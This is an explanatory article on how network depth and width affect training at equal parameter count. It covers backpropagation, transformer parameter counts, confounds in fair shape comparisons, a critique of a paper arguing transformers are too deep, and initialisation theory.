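# How depth and width affect neural network training at equal parameter count

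## Depth, width, parameter count and backpropagation

An artificial neural network is a function made of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The network's depth $L$ is the number of layers that a signal passes through in sequence, and its width $n$ is the number of units in a layer. In a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, the width is the size of the vector that passes from each layer to the next. Training adjusts the network's weights, and the parameter count $N$ is the number of these weights. For a fixed $N$, a designer can choose between many narrow layers and a few wide ones, and this choice is the network's shape. Networks with the same parameter count but different shapes can learn at different speeds, pick up patterns in a different order and end with different errors on new data.

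### Layers, loss and the training step

A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and puts the sum through a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function. The most popular activation function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, replaces negative sums by zero and leaves positive sums alone. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) writes the work of a whole layer in one line:

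$$a^{(\ell)} = \sigma\left(W^{(\ell)} a^{(\ell-1)} + b^{(\ell)}\right)$$

Here $a^{(\ell-1)}$ is the output of the previous layer, $W^{(\ell)}$ is the matrix of weights in layer $\ell$, $b^{(\ell)}$ contains the biases and $\sigma$ is the activation function. Without $\sigma$, a stack of 36 layers could compute only what a single layer can, because a product of matrices is also a matrix.

The loss, written $C$, is a number that measures how far the network's outputs lie from the correct ones. It might be the average squared difference. For language models the usual loss is the cross-entropy, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight, and each slope tells how fast the loss would change if that weight moved slightly and all the others stayed put. In a training step, the computer works out the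 gradient on a small batch of examples and moves every weight a little way downhill:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial C}{\partial w}$$

The factor $\eta$ is the learning rate, or step size. Each slope describes the effect of changing one weight while the others stay fixed, but the step changes all the weights at once. The resulting error is negligible for a very small step but grows with the step size.

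### How backpropagation gives each weight its gradient

Backpropagation applies the chain rule from the loss back to the first layer. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) introduces it with two operations, $z = 3x + 1$ followed by a loss of $z^2$. For $x = 2$, the forward pass gives $z = 7$ and a loss of 49, and the computer stores the 7. The backward pass starts at the loss and uses the stored 7 to compute its slope with respect to $z$, which is $2z = 14$. The slope of $z$ with respect to $x$ is 3, so the slope of the loss with respect to $x$ is $14 \times 3 = 42$.

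If the 3 is an adjustable weight, the slope of $z$ with respect to that weight is $x$, which is 2, so the weight's gradient is $14 \times 2 = 28$. A training step with a learning rate of 0.01 lowers the weight from 3 to 2.72, and the loss falls from 49 to about 41.5.

A full network needs the same calculation for every unit. Write $z_j^{(\ell)}$ for the sum that unit $j$ in layer $\ell$ computes before the activation function, and $\delta_j^{(\ell)}$ for the slope of the loss with respect to that sum. This slope is the unit's error. The derivation in *Mathematics of Data Science* arrives at two equations:

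$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial w_{jk}^{(\ell)}} = \delta_j^{(\ell)}\, a_k^{(\ell-1)}, \qquad \delta_j^{(\ell)} = \sigma'\!\left(z_j^{(\ell)}\right) \sum_i w_{ij}^{(\ell+1)}\, \delta_i^{(\ell+1)}$$

The left-hand equation gives the gradient of a weight as the error of the unit it feeds times the activation it multiplies. The right-hand equation gives a unit's error as a weighted sum of the errors in the next layer, times the slope of the activation function. The computer starts with the error at the output and works backward, using each layer's errors to compute those of the layer below, so one backward pass yields all $N$ gradients.

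In these equations, the activation $a_k^{(\ell-1)}$ depends on the weights of every earlier layer, and the error $\delta_j^{(\ell)}$ depends on the weights of every later one, so a change in any layer alters the gradients in all the others. Depth sets how many times the error is multiplied by a weight matrix, and width sets the number of terms in each sum. In a plain 36-layer network, the error reaches the first layer after 35 of these multiplications, compared with 8 in a 9-layer network. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) described the procedure in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* and reported that the hidden units, those between input and output, came to represent important features of the task, and that "the interactions of these units" captured its regularities.

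### Two networks with one billion weights

In a fully connected network each of the $n$ units in a layer receives $n$ numbers, which takes $n^2$ weights per layer and about

$$N \approx L n^2$$

in all, if one ignores the biases and the different sizes of the input and output layers. Depth enters this formula once and width enters it squared. Four layers of 100 units have 40,000 weights, and so does one layer of 200 units.

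A transformer obeys the same rule with a larger constant. It cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries one vector of length $n$ for each. Every layer has an attention stage, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward stage, a small fully connected network that works on each token's vector separately. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, counted the weights stage by stage. Attention uses four matrices of size $n \times n$: three prepare the vectors that determine which tokens matter to one another and what information moves between them, and the fourth projects the result back. That makes $4n^2$. The feed-forward stage expands the vector to length $4n$ and shrinks it again, which adds $8n^2$. The total is

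$$N \approx 12 L n^2$$

This count excludes the embedding table, which holds one vector of length $n$ for each vocabulary entry. The table doubles in size when the width doubles, whatever the depth, so including it would make the parameter counts of the different shapes unequal.

Dividing a network's depth by four and doubling its width leaves the parameter count unchanged, because $12 \times 36 \times n^2 = 12 \times 9 \times (2n)^2$. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, trained such a pair while designing a small language model at the video company Bilibili. One network had 36 layers, the other had 9 wider ones, and each had 1.01 billion weights, excluding embeddings. The report gives the depths and the count, and the approximate widths follow from the formula.

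| | Deep network | Wide network |
|---|---|---|
| Layers, $L$ | 36 | 9 |
| Width, $n$ | about 1,530 | about 3,060 |
| Weights per layer, $12n^2$ | 28 million | 112 million |
| Parameter count without embeddings | 1.01 billion | 1.01 billion |
| Depth-to-width ratio, $L/n$ | 0.024 | 0.003 |

The depth-to-width ratio differs by a factor of eight, although the number of weights does not differ at all.

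We can check the formula against Index-1.9B, a model released by Bilibili. It has 36 layers and a width of 2,048, for which $12Ln^2$ gives 1.81 billion parameters; Li and colleagues state 1.9 billion. The formula gives a lower count because it assumes two matrices in the feed-forward stage, while Index-1.9B uses a variant (SwiGLU) with three, each 2,048 by 5,888. Counting those brings the total to 1.91 billion. If the deep and wide networks had the same proportions, both would have to be about 2.5 per cent narrower to keep their parameter count, and the wide network would still be twice as wide as the deep one.

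Transformers also contain two devices that make deep stacks easier to train. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output:

$$a^{(\ell+1)} = a^{(\ell)} + f\!\left(a^{(\ell)}\right)$$

With a residual connection, each layer adds a change to a running sum instead of replacing the vector. The deep network makes 36 such changes to a vector of 1,530 numbers, and the wide one makes 9 to a vector of 3,060. On the backward pass, the same connection lets the error bypass the layer, so the 35 multiplications counted above apply to only one of many paths.

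Normalisation rescales a vector to a standard size. The version in Index-1.9B divides every entry by the vector's root mean square, then multiplies each entry by a learned scale factor. Before that multiplication, (3, 4) and (300, 400) both become roughly (0.85, 1.13). A sum that has grown over many layers therefore enters the next layer's calculation at an ordinary scale.

### What one can compare along a training trajectory

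A training trajectory is the path that the weights, the loss and the learned function take during training. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, compare it to an object moving through space, with the weights as coordinates and the gradients as forces. They also note that an experimenter can record every weight, activation, gradient and loss value along the way.

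Networks of different shapes can't be compared weight by weight, though, because no weight in the 36-layer network has a counterpart in the 9-layer one. Comparisons have to use quantities that both networks share, most commonly the loss over training steps. The two loss curves can cross, so the network with the lower loss at one step may have the higher loss later.

The order in which a network learns patterns is a finer measure than its loss, because two networks with the same loss can have learned different parts of the task. This order is clearest in deep linear networks, which are stacks of layers without activation functions. From suitable starting weights, they learn strong correlations between input and output before weaker ones. Simon and colleagues list greater depth among the factors that strengthen this tendency.

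Curvature is the rate at which the slope of the loss changes as the weights change. Where the curvature is high, a step of ordinary length overshoots the minimum, so the largest curvature, known as sharpness, limits how high the learning rate can be. Two networks with identical training loss can still differ in their error on new data.

### What a shape can represent, what training finds and what generalises

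Arguments about depth often treat three questions as one: which functions a model can represent, when learning from a finite sample generalizes to new cases, and how the training process works. According to Simon and colleagues, theorists took these up in that order, with training the most recent.

George Cybenko proved in 1989 that a network with a single hidden layer and a sigmoidal activation function can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region arbitrarily closely if it has enough units. Depth is therefore never strictly necessary for approximating these functions, but it can greatly reduce the number of units needed. *Mathematics of Data Science* gives the product of $d$ inputs, $x_1 x_2 \cdots x_d$, as an example of this depth separation. A shallow network needs a number of units that grows exponentially with $d$, while a deep network needs a number proportional to $d$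 because it can multiply the inputs in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on.

This result does not show which billion-weight network to train. The theorem shows that good weights exist, but not that training can find them by starting from random weights and following local slopes. The separation is also between very shallow networks and deep ones, and a 9-layer network already counts as deep, because nine layers could multiply 512 inputs together if each layer carried out one round of pairwise products. No one knows whether predicting text resembles multiplying a long list of numbers. According to the textbook, constructions of this kind shed little light on the success of deep learning.

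The difference between fitting the training data and generalising is clearest when a network has more weights than it needs to fit its training examples. Many settings of the weights then fit the data perfectly, but only some of them predict new cases well. Belkin (2021), in *Fit without fear*, a survey of the mathematics of deep learning, stresses that which solution training reaches depends on the details of the optimisation process. Shape affects that process, so two networks can fit the same data equally well and still perform differently on new data. This matters less for language models trained on a great deal of text. Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers of many shapes almost to convergence and saw no overfitting, except possibly in the very largest. This suggests that differences between shapes in that setting come mainly from how well each one trains.

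Belkin's survey says that adding layers appears to have "very different effects from increasing the width", even at the same total number of weights. Wider networks generally do better than narrower ones, but very deep networks can do worse than shallower ones, and Belkin takes this as a sign that simple parameter counting has limits. By contrast, Kaplan and colleagues had reported a year earlier that for transformers with a fixed $N$, excluding embeddings, the balance of depth and width hardly affected the loss within reasonable limits. The two statements can both be true, since the study Belkin cites on very deep networks concerns convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, and Kaplan's claim does not cover extreme shapes. Even when depth and width have little effect on the loss, they can affect performance on other measures. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, a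 36-layer network scored consistently higher on benchmarks than a 9-layer network with the same number of weights and amount of computation.

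## Making a fair comparison between a deep and a wide network

The 36-layer network scored higher on the benchmarks than the 9-layer one, but this is evidence about the effect of shape only if the networks did not differ in any other way. In a matched comparison, the networks have the same parameter count and researchers report every other difference between them. Li and colleagues, however, trained only one network of each shape and did not report tuning the learning rate for either.

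### Counting the weights

The experimenter must first decide whether the parameter count includes embeddings. If both networks used the 65,029-entry vocabulary of Index-1.9B, the embedding table would hold 99 million weights in the deep network and 199 million in the wide one. Many models have a second table of the same size at the output, which would widen the gap to about 200 million weights, a fifth of the weights in the layers.

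Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared ten transformer designs in many shapes in *DepthBench*, counting parameters both with and without embeddings. When they fixed the total at about 400 million, the 16-layer network had 284 million weights in its layers and the 70-layer network had 345 million, because a narrower network has fewer embedding weights. Those 61 million extra weights could have explained an advantage for depth, so they also trained a set of networks with about 300 million weights in the layers. In this set, the deepest network had the smallest total. Two designs with modified residual connections improved with depth under both counts, so the embeddings can't have caused the improvement.

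Leaving parameters out of the count can make depth and width seem to differ when they hardly do. In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023), the best network size for a given amount of computation seemed much smaller when scaling depth than when scaling width. The paper traced this to a layer left out of the parameter count for the depth experiments, which would have made up 16 to 90 per cent of the parameters but at most 2 per cent of the computation. The two results were much closer when size was measured by computation instead.

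### Tuning, repeats and the stopping rule

According to Google's tuning guide, *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, networks with different numbers of hidden layers are comparable only if the experimenter tunes the learning rate separately for each. If the best rate lies at the edge of the range tried, the range was probably too narrow. If another setting, such as the activation function, stays fixed, the conclusion applies only to the value used.

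The learning rate can affect the loss as much as shape does. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), the best rate fell from 0.016 at 8 layers to 0.008 at 24, with width growing in proportion, unless the experimenters corrected for depth. Raising the 8-layer model's rate from its best value to 0.020 increased its loss by 0.023 nats. A nat is the unit of cross-entropy loss calculated with natural logarithms, and an increase of 0.023 means the model typically gives the correct token about 2 per cent less probability. Wang and colleagues tried four learning rates for each shape and found the same difference, 0.023 nats, between standard transformers with 16 and 32 layers, which a slightly wrong learning rate could have hidden or doubled.

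The Bilibili results were also sensitive to the learning rate. Li and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model with peak learning rates of 0.0002 and 0.0005, and the higher rate gave better benchmark scores throughout training. Without tuning the rate separately for each network, one can't tell how much of the 36-layer network's lead came from a rate that happened to suit it.

Each shape also needs several runs with different random seeds. The seed determines the initial weights and usually the order of the training data, so repeated runs show how much the result varies for a fixed shape. Networks of different shapes should be trained on the same data in the same order, but they can't share initial weights because their weight matrices have different sizes. If repeating every setting is impractical, repeating a few helps. *Are Wider Nets Better Given the Same Number of Parameters?*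 (Golubeva, Neyshabur and Gur-Ari, 2020) averaged results over three seeds on small image datasets. On the much larger ImageNet, it repeated only two settings, and accuracy varied by less than 0.1 per cent.

Both networks should train for the same number of tokens, chosen in advance, and the learning-rate schedule has to end at that point. The final loss should be measured on text that neither network has seen. Li and colleagues trained a small model with three schedules and got almost the same final validation loss from each. The schedule that holds the rate constant for most of training had a higher loss until the rate began to fall, so stopping early would have made it look worse than it was. Learning rates tuned on short runs may also be too high for longer ones. In *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a study of particle-physics transformers, the best learning rate at a fixed batch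 size fell as the number of training tokens grew.

These details have distorted a central result about language models. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows as computation to the power 0.73, while a later study, known as Chinchilla, found a power of 0.5. With ten times the computation, the best model would be 5.4 times as large under the first rule and 3.2 times as large under the second. *How to scale your HEP ML models* attributes the disagreement to the treatment of embeddings, mismatched schedules and uneven tuning.

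### Equal parameters, equal compute or equal running time

Deep and wide networks should be compared at equal parameter count when storage is the limit, as on a phone. They should be compared at equal compute when the training budget is fixed, and at equal running time when there is a deadline. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) recommends separately reporting the number of stored parameters, the amount of training, and the computation needed to use the model.

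From the operation counts in *DepthBench*, a forward pass costs about

$$2N + 2TLn + 2Vn$$

operations per token, where $N$ excludes embeddings, $T$ is the number of tokens in the text and $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. The first term covers the weights in the layers, the second the comparisons between tokens in attention, and the third the output table. The following values are approximate and assume the vocabulary of Index-1.9B.

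| | Deep network | Wide network |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in the layers, $N$ | 1.01 billion | 1.01 billion |
| Operations per token, text of 4,096 tokens | 2.67 billion | 2.64 billion |
| Operations per token, text of 32,768 tokens | 5.83 billion | 4.22 billion |
| Numbers per token if each layer stores one vector, $Ln$ | 55,080 | 27,540 |
| Layers in sequence, $L$ | 36 | 9 |

With sequences of 4,096 tokens, the deep network uses more compute for attention and the wide one uses more for its output table. These differences nearly cancel, so at equal parameter count the two networks also need nearly equal compute. With sequences of 32,768 tokens, the deep network needs 38 per cent more operations, so at equal compute it could train on only about 72 tokens for every 100 that the wide network trains on.

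The deep network needs more activation memory at any text length. The computer has to keep each layer's activations until the backward pass reaches that layer. Li and colleagues point out that this memory grows as $L$ times $n$, while the parameter count grows as $L$ times $n^2$, so the deep network needs twice as much. At two bytes per number, storing one vector per token in each layer for a 4,096-token text takes about 450 megabytes in the deep network and 225 in the wide one, and a real layer stores several such vectors. The deep network may therefore need smaller batches on each processor, or it may have to discard activations and recompute them, which takes time.

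Running time depends on the machine as well as the network. A processor can spread the work within a layer over many parallel units, but it can't start a layer until the previous one has finished. Wang and colleagues measured the operations needed to process a 4,096-token text in networks of about 400 million parameters, and found 3.0 trillion with 16 layers and 4.4 trillion with 70. Running time on the graphics processors rose more steeply than the number of operations, since deep networks have more sequential steps and smaller matrices. If a training step took 25 per cent longer in the 36-layer network than in the 9-layer network, the 36-layer network would complete only 80 per cent as many steps in a comparison at equal running time.

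Each attention stage divides its work among several heads, which capture different relations between tokens, and no form of matching determines how many heads to use. Wang and colleagues gave every layer 16 heads, so the size of a head fell from 76 numbers to 40 as their networks became narrower. *Wide Attention Is The Way Forward For Transformers* instead holds the total number of heads across all layers constant. With heads of 128 numbers, as in Index-1.9B, the deep network would have 12 heads per layer and 432 in total, and the wide one would have 24 per layer and 216 in total. To reach 432, the wide network would need 48 heads per layer, each of 64 numbers. The experimenter has to state how the number of heads was chosen, and ideally repeats one comparison with a different choice.

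### Changing one dimension without changing the number of weights

When two ordinary networks have the same number of parameters, the deeper one must be narrower, so comparing them can't tell us whether the change in depth or the change in width mattered. Two special constructions avoid this problem.

A network can become wider without gaining weights if most of its possible connections are missing. Golubeva and colleagues widened a network and removed weights at random until the original number remained. The pattern of missing weights stayed fixed during training. If the width of a fully connected layer doubles, three quarters of its possible weights must be removed. Their smallest example had 3,970 weights. With 5 hidden units it was fully connected, and with 640 it kept less than 1 per cent of its possible connections.

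They had also tried saving weights by replacing each weight matrix with a product of two smaller ones. They rejected this as a control because the extra matrix changes the path of training, which lowered accuracy even before they widened the network. Sparse widening often raised accuracy, and the tuning did not favour width, since they had tuned the learning rate only for the smallest dense network. Sparse widening saves little computation on ordinary hardware, which still multiplies by the zeros.

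A network can add depth without adding weights by passing its signal through the same layers several times, as the Universal Transformer does. Four passes through the 9-layer network would give it a depth of 36 layers with the same width and the same 1.01 billion stored weights. Its layers would need four times as much computation, so any gain might come from the extra computation rather than the depth. Training also changes because each weight's gradient becomes the sum of the gradients from its four uses.

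### Judging a claim that transformers are too deep

In *The Depth Delusion* (January 2026), Fahim and Karim argued that most large language models have too many layers. They trained 30 transformers with 2 to 80 layers and 27 million to about 7 billion parameters, and reported that the loss rises beyond a critical depth.

| Scale | Best network | Loss | Deeper network | Loss | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
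| 1 billion | 24 layers | 2.821 | 80 layers | 2.978 | 0.16 |
| 3 billion | 40 layers | 2.519 | 72 layers | 2.681 | 0.16 |
| 7 billion | 32 layers | 2.298 | 64 layers | 2.417 | 0.12 |

A penalty of 0.12 nats is substantial: the deeper model typically gives the correct token 11 per cent less probability. Fahim and Karim explain it by gradient starvation. On their account, the gradient shrinks exponentially on its way back from the last layer:

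$$\|g_\ell\| \approx \|g_L\|\, e^{-(L-\ell)/\tau(n)}$$

Here $\|g_\ell\|$ is the size of the gradient in layer $\ell$, and $\tau(n)$ is the number of layers over which it falls to about 37 per cent. The earliest layers of a very deep network learn too slowly to justify their parameters. Wider networks have a larger $\tau$, so they can support more layers. Fahim and Karim put the critical depth at about $2.43 \ln n$ and advise never exceeding $2.5 \ln n$. By this measure, GPT-3 is too deep, since its 96 layers are about four times the critical depth.

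The learning rate is the main reason for doubt. Every network had a peak rate of 0.0003, and the only reported sweep used 16 layers. It gave a loss of 3.05 at 0.0003, 3.11 at 0.0001 and 3.15 at 0.0006. Doubling the rate therefore raised the loss by 0.10 nats, almost as much as the penalties in the table, and a rate chosen at 16 layers may well be too high for 80. The tuned comparison by Wang and colleagues found a much smaller difference in the same direction for standard transformers, 0.023 nats between 16 and 32 layers. However, their best rate was the same for every shape of a given design, so tuning might not remove the penalty entirely.

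Fahim and Karim also used one seed throughout and inferred that any difference in performance came purely from shape. This doesn't follow, because the same seed still produces different initial weights in networks of different shapes. Their error bars of about 0.01 nats measure how much the loss fluctuated during the last tenth of each run, not how much it would vary between seeds. A new seed is unlikely to remove a gap of 0.16 nats, but it could reverse some of the smaller gaps.

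One of those smaller gaps is their most direct evidence for a critical depth. At a width of 512, the loss was 3.435 with 16 layers, 3.468 with 24 and 3.441 with 32. These networks aren't matched in size, since the parameter count rises from 102 to 152 million. The higher loss at 24 layers is surprising in a larger network, but the fall at 32 layers contradicts their formula. At fixed width, the formula is the sum of a size term, which falls more and more slowly with depth, and a penalty, which grows linearly past the critical depth. Once this sum starts to rise with depth, it can't fall again. Noise between runs, or a learning rate that suited one depth better than another, would explain this pattern more simply.

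The parameter counts are also inconsistent. The 64-layer network appears in the paper with both 6.38 billion and 7.08 billion parameters, against 6.86 or 6.92 billion for the 32-layer network, so it was either 7 per cent smaller or 2 per cent larger. This should make little difference to the comparison, because under the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, 7 per cent fewer parameters would raise the loss by only about 0.01 nats.

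The statistical fit is weaker than its $R^2$ of 0.922 suggests. The exponent for the benefit of more parameters is 0.22, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.21 to 0.65. Because that interval includes zero, the fit can't confirm that larger networks have a lower loss, and it can't reliably separate the effect of size from that of shape. The advice to increase width faster than depth comes from a derivation that sets the depth penalty to zero. The loss then depends on shape only through $Ln^2$, so the derivation gives no reason to prefer one shape over another with the same $Ln^2$.

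The gradient measurements do not support the conclusion that GPT-3 exceeds its critical depth either. Fahim and Karim fitted them with $\tau = 2.06\,n^{0.44}$, and their appendix equates the critical depth with $\tau$. For GPT-3's width of 12,288, this gives 130 layers, more than its actual 96. The conclusion depends on the logarithmic formula, which gives 23 layers, but a logarithmic curve fitted the gradient data much less well. Small gradients also do not necessarily mean slow learning. These experiments used the AdamW optimiser, which divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size, so a layer with uniformly smaller gradients still takes steps of about the same length.

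The remaining evidence is against extreme depth. At one billion parameters, the losses were 2.847 with 12 layers, 2.821 with 24, 2.839 with 48, 2.897 with 64 and 2.978 with 80. Loss barely changed between 12 and 48 layers, and the 48-layer network did slightly better than the 12-layer one. The best networks at all three scales have more layers than the $2.5 \ln n$ rule allows. These results give no reason to expect a 9-layer network to do better than a 36-layer one.

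A fairly small experiment would show whether the penalty remains after tuning the learning rate. The 24- and 80-layer networks would each be retrained on the same data with five peak learning rates, say from 0.000075 to 0.0012, and the best setting for each would be repeated with two more seeds. Fahim and Karim's 24-layer run took 9.6 hours, so all 14 runs would take about six days on the same hardware, or somewhat longer if the deeper network is slower. If the gap stays above 0.1 nats, very deep transformers of this type really are worse. If it shrinks to 0.02 or 0.03, the learning rate caused most of it. Recording how far the weights in each layer move would also test the starvation account. Some evidence may already exist in the Gemstones, a collection of more than 4,000 training checkpoints from McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues that covers many shapes up to two billion parameters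 and includes runs with different learning rates.

### A checklist of confounds

| Confound | How it shows in the results |
|---|---|
| Unequal treatment of embeddings | The gap changes when one counts only the weights in the layers, most of all in small models with large vocabularies |
| One learning rate for every shape | A different rate improves the losing network by as much as the gap, or its best rate lies at the edge of the range |
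| Too few seeds | Two runs of the same network differ by as much as the two shapes do, or the loss moves up and down as depth increases |
| Unfinished learning-rate schedule | The gap changes abruptly when the learning rate starts to fall |
| Unequal compute or running time | The deeper network has the lower loss at equal tokens but the higher loss at equal operations or hours |
| Different attention heads | The gap changes when the experimenter fixes the size of a head instead of the number of heads |
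| An extreme shape standing for all deep networks | Moderately deep networks match the wide ones, and only the deepest do worse |
| One type of residual connection | The order of the shapes reverses in a different design |

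## Checking that signals and gradients reach every layer

A network starts with random weights. If their scale is wrong, the signal shrinks or grows at every layer, and training may never make progress. The problem is worse in a deep network because the error compounds over more layers. A bad starting scale could therefore keep the 36-layer network from training while barely affecting the 9-layer one, which would look like evidence against depth. The experimenter should rule this out before tuning either network.

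### From the input to the output

In this example, a plain fully connected network has $n$ ReLU units in every layer, no biases and no residual connections. Each weight comes independently from a distribution that is symmetric around zero and has variance $v$, and $M_\ell$ is the mean square of the activations in layer $\ell$.

Squaring a unit's weighted sum, $z_j = \sum_k w_{jk} a_k$, produces products of two different weights, which average to zero, and $n$ squared terms, which average to $v a_k^2$ each. The mean square of the sum is therefore $n v M_{\ell-1}$. The sum is as likely to be negative as positive, so the ReLU halves the mean square:

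$$\mathbb{E}[M_\ell] = \frac{n v}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[M_{\ell-1}]$$

The factor is 1 when $v = 2/n$, so this variance keeps the average signal constant at any depth. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) proposed the rule, which most people call He initialisation after the paper's first author, Kaiming He. With the widths in the running example, the weights would need a standard deviation of 0.036 in the deep network and 0.026 in the wide one.

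With any other variance, the error compounds from layer to layer. If the variance is 10 per cent too low, each layer multiplies the mean square by 0.9, which leaves $0.9^{50} \approx 0.005$ of its original value after 50 layers. If the variance is 10 per cent too high, the mean square grows by a factor of $1.1^{50} \approx 117$ over the same depth. Hanin and Rolnick (2018) point out in *How to Start Training* that larger errors are easy to make. Some popular rules use a variance of $1/n$, which suits other activation functions. At the time, the Keras and PyTorch versions of He initialisation also cut off the normal distribution at two standard deviations, which lowered the variance by 23 per cent.

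| Weight variance | Factor per layer | Mean square after 9 layers | Mean square after 36 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1/n$ | 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.000000000015 |
| $2/n$, cut off at two standard deviations | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.0001 |
| $2/n$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $4/n$ | 2 | 512 | 69 billion |

Hanin and Rolnick tested the effect on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, by counting the passes through the data that a network needed to reach 20 per cent accuracy, twice the rate of guessing. Networks with the right variance needed few passes at every depth, and a 100-layer network needed fewer than a 10-layer one. The two networks had different parameter counts, because width was set equal to depth and the 100-layer network was therefore also ten times as wide. The result still shows that depth alone need not delay the start of training.

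### From the loss back to the first layer

The same argument applies to the errors $\delta_j^{(\ell)}$ in backpropagation. Each is a weighted sum of $n$ terms, multiplied by a ReLU slope that is 1 for about half the units and 0 for the rest. The mean square of the error is therefore also multiplied by $nv/2$ at each layer on the way back, and a variance of $2/n$ keeps it constant too. If the layers differ in width, one variance can't keep both the signals and the errors exactly constant, because the forward factor depends on the number of units feeding a layer and the backward factor depends on the number of units it feeds.

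A weight's gradient is the product of an error and an activation, so it depends on both the forward and backward passes. Suppose each layer of a 36-layer network multiplies the mean square of both signals by 0.9. At any layer, the activation has shrunk once for each layer before it and the error once for each layer after it, which makes 35 reductions in total. The mean square gradient is therefore about $0.9^{35} \approx 0.025$ of its proper value in every layer. A plot of the weight gradients by layer would be flat and look healthy, so it's necessary to record the activations and errors separately.

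### Order, chaos and the depth that information can travel

A signal can keep its size but lose information. For example, if two different images reach the last layer as almost the same vector, the network can't tell them apart. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) studied this in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* using mean-field theory, which replaces the average over the units in a layer with its expected value. This is exact only for infinitely wide layers, but Blumenfeld, Gilboa and Soudry (2019) report in *A Mean Field Theory of Quantized Deep Networks* that the theory's predictions usually work once layers have hundreds of units.

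Poole and colleagues gave the weights a variance of $\sigma_w^2/n$ and the biases a variance of $\sigma_b^2$. Their main example was the tanh activation function, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. The mean square of the sums settled at a fixed value $q^*$, often within 4 layers, while the correlation between two inputs took about 20 layers to settle. What happens to two nearby inputs depends on

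$$\chi_1 = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\phi'\!\left(\sqrt{q^*}\,z\right)^2\right]$$

where $\phi'$ is the slope of the activation function and $z$ is a standard normal variable. This number is the factor by which one layer multiplies the squared distance between the two inputs. Below 1, the network is in the ordered phase, where the inputs converge. Above 1, it is in the chaotic phase, where even very similar inputs drift apart. The boundary, $\chi_1 = 1$, is the edge of chaos. A ReLU network with a weight variance of $2/n$ lies on it, because $\sigma_w^2 = 2$ and the squared slope averages one half.

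The same factor governs the backward pass, as Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) showed in *Deep Information Propagation*. Gradients vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic phase. In random tanh networks with 240 layers of 300 units, the gradient rose or fell exponentially from layer to layer, over many orders of magnitude. In the ordered phase, the depth scale

$$\xi = -\frac{1}{\ln \chi_1}$$

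is the number of layers over which a small difference between inputs falls to 37 per cent, measured by the squared distance. It is about 9.5 layers for $\chi_1 = 0.9$ and infinite at the edge of chaos. Schoenholz and colleagues trained networks with 10 to 300 layers on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and found that training worked up to a depth of about $6\xi$. They had no explanation for the number six.

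By this rule, a plain 36-layer network needs a $\chi_1$ of at least 0.85 in the ordered phase, while a 9-layer network can train with a value as low as 0.51. The deep network is harder to initialise, but a good initialisation removes the limit.

Dropout, which switches off random units during training, brings back the limit on trainable depth because two copies of the same input pass through different sets of units and no longer match. Schoenholz and colleagues found that switching off 1 per cent of the units limited trainable depth to about 100 layers. In these networks, the size of the gradient remained stable near the critical variance, but the correlations between inputs, and between their gradients, did not, so a stable gradient size is not enough to ensure that a deep network can be trained.

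Even on the edge of chaos, larger differences between inputs shrink. Let $\varepsilon$ be 1 minus the correlation between two inputs. For smooth activation functions such as tanh,

$$\varepsilon_\ell = \frac{\varepsilon_0}{1 + c\,\varepsilon_0\,\ell}$$

where $c$ grows with the size of the signal. After many layers this approaches $1/(c\ell)$, whatever the starting value. A smaller signal slows the process but leaves the network closer to linear.

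### What width adds

The calculations so far give averages over many random networks, but an experimenter trains only one or a few. A single network departs from the average because each layer has a finite number of units. With normally distributed weights and no biases, each sum $z$ in a ReLU layer has variance $2M$, where $M$ is the mean square activation in the layer before. Its fourth power averages $12M^2$, the ReLU halves this to $6M^2$, and subtracting the squared mean leaves a variance of $5M^2$ for one squared activation. Averaging over $n$ units divides the variance by $n$. These small fluctuations multiply from layer to layer:

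$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[M_L^2]}{\mathbb{E}[M_L]^2} = \prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(1 + \frac{5}{n_\ell}\right) \approx \exp\left(5\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{1}{n_\ell}\right)$$

The spread between networks therefore depends on the sum of the reciprocals of the layer widths. If all $L$ layers have width $n$, this sum is $L/n$, the depth-to-width ratio.

Gradients follow the same pattern. Hanin (2018) proved in *Which Neural Net Architectures Give Rise to Exploding and Vanishing Gradients?* that with a weight variance of $2/n$, the mean squared slope of an output with respect to an input does not depend on depth, but its fluctuations grow exponentially with the sum of reciprocal widths. These fluctuations occur both between and within networks, so a learning rate that suits one set of starting weights may not suit another, and a rate that suits some weights in a network may be much too high or too low for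 others. In *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies*, Hanin (2022) extended the analysis to a broad class of activation functions and described $L/n$ as the network's effective depth.

Hanin and Rolnick tested the theory on MNIST with narrow networks, averaging over 100 runs for each design. Layers alternating between 30 and 10 units have the same sum of reciprocals as layers of 15 units, because $1/30 + 1/10 = 2/15$. At equal depth, the two designs started training at about the same speed, although the alternating one has a third more weights. Networks with layers of 20 units started faster at every depth. For a given depth and parameter count, equal widths minimize the sum of reciprocals.

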